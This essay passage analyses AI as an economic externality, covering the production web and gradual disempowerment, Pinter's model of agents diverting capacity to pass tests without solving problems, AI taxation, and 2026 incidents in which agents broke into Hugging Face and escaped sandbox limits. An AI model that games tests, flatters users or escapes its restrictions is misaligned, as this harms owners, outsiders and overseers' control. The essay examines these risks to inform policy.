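*TASRA* includes a story about what could happen if firms stopped needing people. Companies adopt software that helps managers, and then let it replace them. Firms that keep human managers are slower and more expensive, so they fail or automate too. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because those deals close faster. Eventually mining, construction, power and freight companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which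 its software learned by imitating human executives.

Life gets better at first, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Then the web starts using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The change is too gradual to provoke a united response, and by the time people are sure of it, they depend on the web for their basic needs. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. They expect an AI industry could resist regulation in the same way, only faster. Auditing one company at a time would miss the problem, so they want regulators who can see how AI systems interact across companies.

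*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses of economic and political influence can also reinforce each other. People who earn less have less political influence, and a government that raises its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens.

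The main objection is that people would still own the companies. When Critch published an earlier version of his story in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it depends on AI systems failing to do what the people they work for want. If the software served a company's shareholders, it would warn them that the company was using up their oxygen. On this view, the production web is an ordinary failure of direct alignment, repeated in many firms.

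The objection is strong against the most extreme part of the story, since no shareholder wants to suffocate, but weaker against the earlier stages. Good advice wouldn't change which choice earns each of Gordon's fishermen the most. AI advisers might help people reach and enforce agreements, but they would also help each party evade them. Many people also own no shares, so their protection would depend on their votes.

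Oil states give some idea of how much protection that is. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway has remained a democracy, probably in part because it already was one when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, but Norway has had oil for only a few decades, so its example can't show for how long. AI companies can't yet ignore the public. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) says that American voters showed in the midterm elections that they view AI unfavourably.

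### Ways in which AI may be easier to correct

One developer can retrain a model and change how every copy on its servers behaves, whereas no single decision could have changed all of London's household fires. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which a few companies made and could replace with other products. An AI developer can often sell a safer version of the same model, but if safety means releasing it a year later than a competitor, the developer is closer to the position of Ethyl, which sold the lead additive.

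AI systems can also learn objectives that cover more than a price does. The price of bananas contained no information about lobsters, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about poisoned rivers, and its developers can reward it for taking such harms into account. Giving an unpriced good even a rough weight can help a lot, as giving air half its true weight did in the output-and-air example. But a system that knows what people value may not act on it, and human raters can reward answers that only look considerate.

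Better measurement may be the largest advantage. It took Patterson years to show how much lead people carried, and nobody recorded who breathed the smoke from a given chimney. AI agents work on computers, which can log each step the agents take. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Few polluters could have listed those they had harmed. AI could also make older harms easier to detect, for example by searching medical records for clusters of disease.

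Still, OpenAI holds the logs, as 3M held the early evidence on PFAS. It is also much easier to detect a break-in from logs than to detect that a chatbot has slowly made its users lonelier.

### How prices can restrain an AI agent

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by the economist Gabor Pinter, examines one way markets might discipline AI. In the paper's model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as finding ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Its objective includes both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent divides the capacity. The agent keeps diverting capacity until the next unit would reduce expected profit by more than it raises the score.

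Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity scarcer and therefore more valuable. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if a single agent diverted half its capacity, one more unit of useful work would be worth about 59% more to its firm than if the agent diverted nothing. If every agent did the same, firms would also want fewer workers. Wages would fall by about 13%, and with labour cheaper, that unit would be worth about 74% more. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. A fuel bill similarly limits how much a factory pollutes, but with diversion, workers pay part of the cost through lower wages.

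A shared risk of disaster weakens the discipline. Pinter assumes that as agents divert more capacity in total, they raise the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income, such as agents from one firm breaking into another's systems. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's test score. Agents who expect a disaster therefore see less value in honest work and divert more, which makes the disaster more likely. If a disaster reduced the score and the profits in the same proportion, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still endanger other firms.

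If a disaster is severe enough, the same economy can settle in very different states. In the next table, the disaster destroys 99% of output. The paper gives the diversion levels, and the other columns follow from its equations.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

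The middle state, at 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they divert more than they expected, and the economy moves towards 87%. If they expect slightly less, it moves towards 3%. Two economies with identical technology and agents could end up with very different levels of diversion because of what the agents expect of each other.

All of this depends on the agent caring somewhat about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, no matter what happened to wages. Prices also restrain misbehaviour only when it uses up something scarce. A chatbot that flatters its users needs no more computing power than an honest one, so flattery adds nothing to the owner's costs and may even raise profits.

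### Too much AI capacity, or too little

An owner deciding how much capacity to install takes wages and the risk of disaster as given, because one firm barely affects either. When all firms expand together, wages rise, so useful work earns less and agents divert more. The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which encourages still more diversion. In an economy with one industry, firms therefore install too much, as long as this feedback isn't too strong. In Pinter's example, each firm installs 1 unit, while the best amount is about 0.86 units.

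With two industries, firms can also install too little AI capacity. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices, and buyers need both. If device makers install more AI capacity, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, which draws the software agents back to useful work. Device makers ignore this benefit because it goes to other people.

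In a numerical example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert only 0.25%. Each extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.63 units in the first industry and lowers it by 0.02 units in the second. A small charge on capacity makes people better off if it applies to the first industry alone or equally to both, but worse off if it applies only to the second. The case for underinvestment disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

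Owners can also pay for checks that make cheating less rewarding, such as hidden tests, and they don't necessarily buy too few. When every firm checks more, useful production grows and wages rise, which undoes some of the gain. But Pinter finds that moving a little money from new capacity to checking makes people better off, so how much firms spend on safety relative to capacity may matter more than the total.

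Many firms might also hand control of their agents to the same AI provider, which could either reduce or increase diversion. A provider that large would take into account that a disaster threatens all its clients, which discourages diversion, but also that diversion lowers the wages those clients pay, which encourages it.

Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter instead asked versions of the AI models Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, three times each, to estimate how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. The models' central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster within a year. Shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion in these cases. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, including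 two in which the chance of disaster was much higher, about 68% in one and 83% in the other.

These figures are a survey of opinion. Pinter points out that the low level of diversion is largely an input to the exercise, and he couldn't verify the exact versions of the models. The models were also assessing the reliability of systems like themselves. The theory is more useful than the figures because it identifies what to measure: how strongly agents respond to profit, and whether they would lose anything they care about in a disaster.

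### Taxing the harm from AI

When firms ignore a harm they cause, the textbook remedy is to charge them for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share out AI's gains and costs, and to pay for oversight.

Most of the American proposals they describe do more to share the gains than to discourage harm. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly would have technology firms contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Neither plan gives a company much reason to choose a safer model, because a safe company and a reckless one of the same size would presumably pay the same.

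Data centres are the easiest target for pricing because utilities already meter their electricity and water. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Higher electricity prices are partly a pecuniary externality, since power companies gain some of what residents lose. But if a utility builds lines for a data centre that then uses little power, real resources are wasted, and the utility may spread the cost over everyone's bills. The Ohio rule addresses that waste more directly than a tax on electricity would.

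Even here, Faivre and Cen find it hard to settle what to tax and whom. The same servers may run a search engine and an AI model, so officials would have to decide how much of the electricity to attribute to AI. They would also have to choose between taxing the developer, the company that uses the model and the owner of the building. If the rate were high, companies might move their computing abroad. Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax is suitable for violations of rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

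A tax on computing power would be a poor way to price the risk of catastrophe, because a dangerous model and a safe one can take the same amount of computing to train. It would be like taxing bananas instead of chlordecone, a pesticide once used to grow them. A true Pigouvian tax would equal the expected damage. If a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the tax is $10 billion. If the chance is one in a million, the tax is $100 million. Nobody can currently tell these two cases apart. Holding the company liable afterward wouldn't solve the problem, because no company could pay $100 trillion.

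### Pauses, pledges and the White House accord

The events of 2026 are an early test of how quickly people correct AI systems. In July, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times reports that it resumed training on 1 October. The sequence from escape to repair took weeks, whereas the lead and PFAS cases took decades.

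That speed is encouraging, but a developer that loses control of its own agents suffers directly, through lawsuits, lost customers and risk to its own systems. The single-owner test suggests companies correct this kind of harm fastest. A harder test would be a profitable product that slowly harmed people who weren't its customers.

A quick pause is also weak evidence of a lasting fix. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925 and resumed them the next year. OpenAI went further by fixing specific flaws, but outsiders had not confirmed all of the fixes.

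Promises to hold back have proved less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its position is like that of a fisherman who would stop catching cod if he could be sure the other boats would stop too.

A joint agreement could in principle solve that problem. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document provides for internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary and, according to Baker Botts, has no formal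 enforcement mechanism. Unenforced promises helped the groups in Ostrom's experiments, so the accord could have some effect, but those players met face to face and had only a few dollars at stake.

Since then, the signatories have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's early December report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will still choose and pay the auditors themselves unless the government decides otherwise. The lead industry's long patronage of Robert Kehoe is a reason to worry about this arrangement.

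Existing law may matter more than the accord. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is considering how to apply existing liability laws. It has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' controls on AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A court could then hold a developer to the accord's standards even though the accord itself isn't enforceable.
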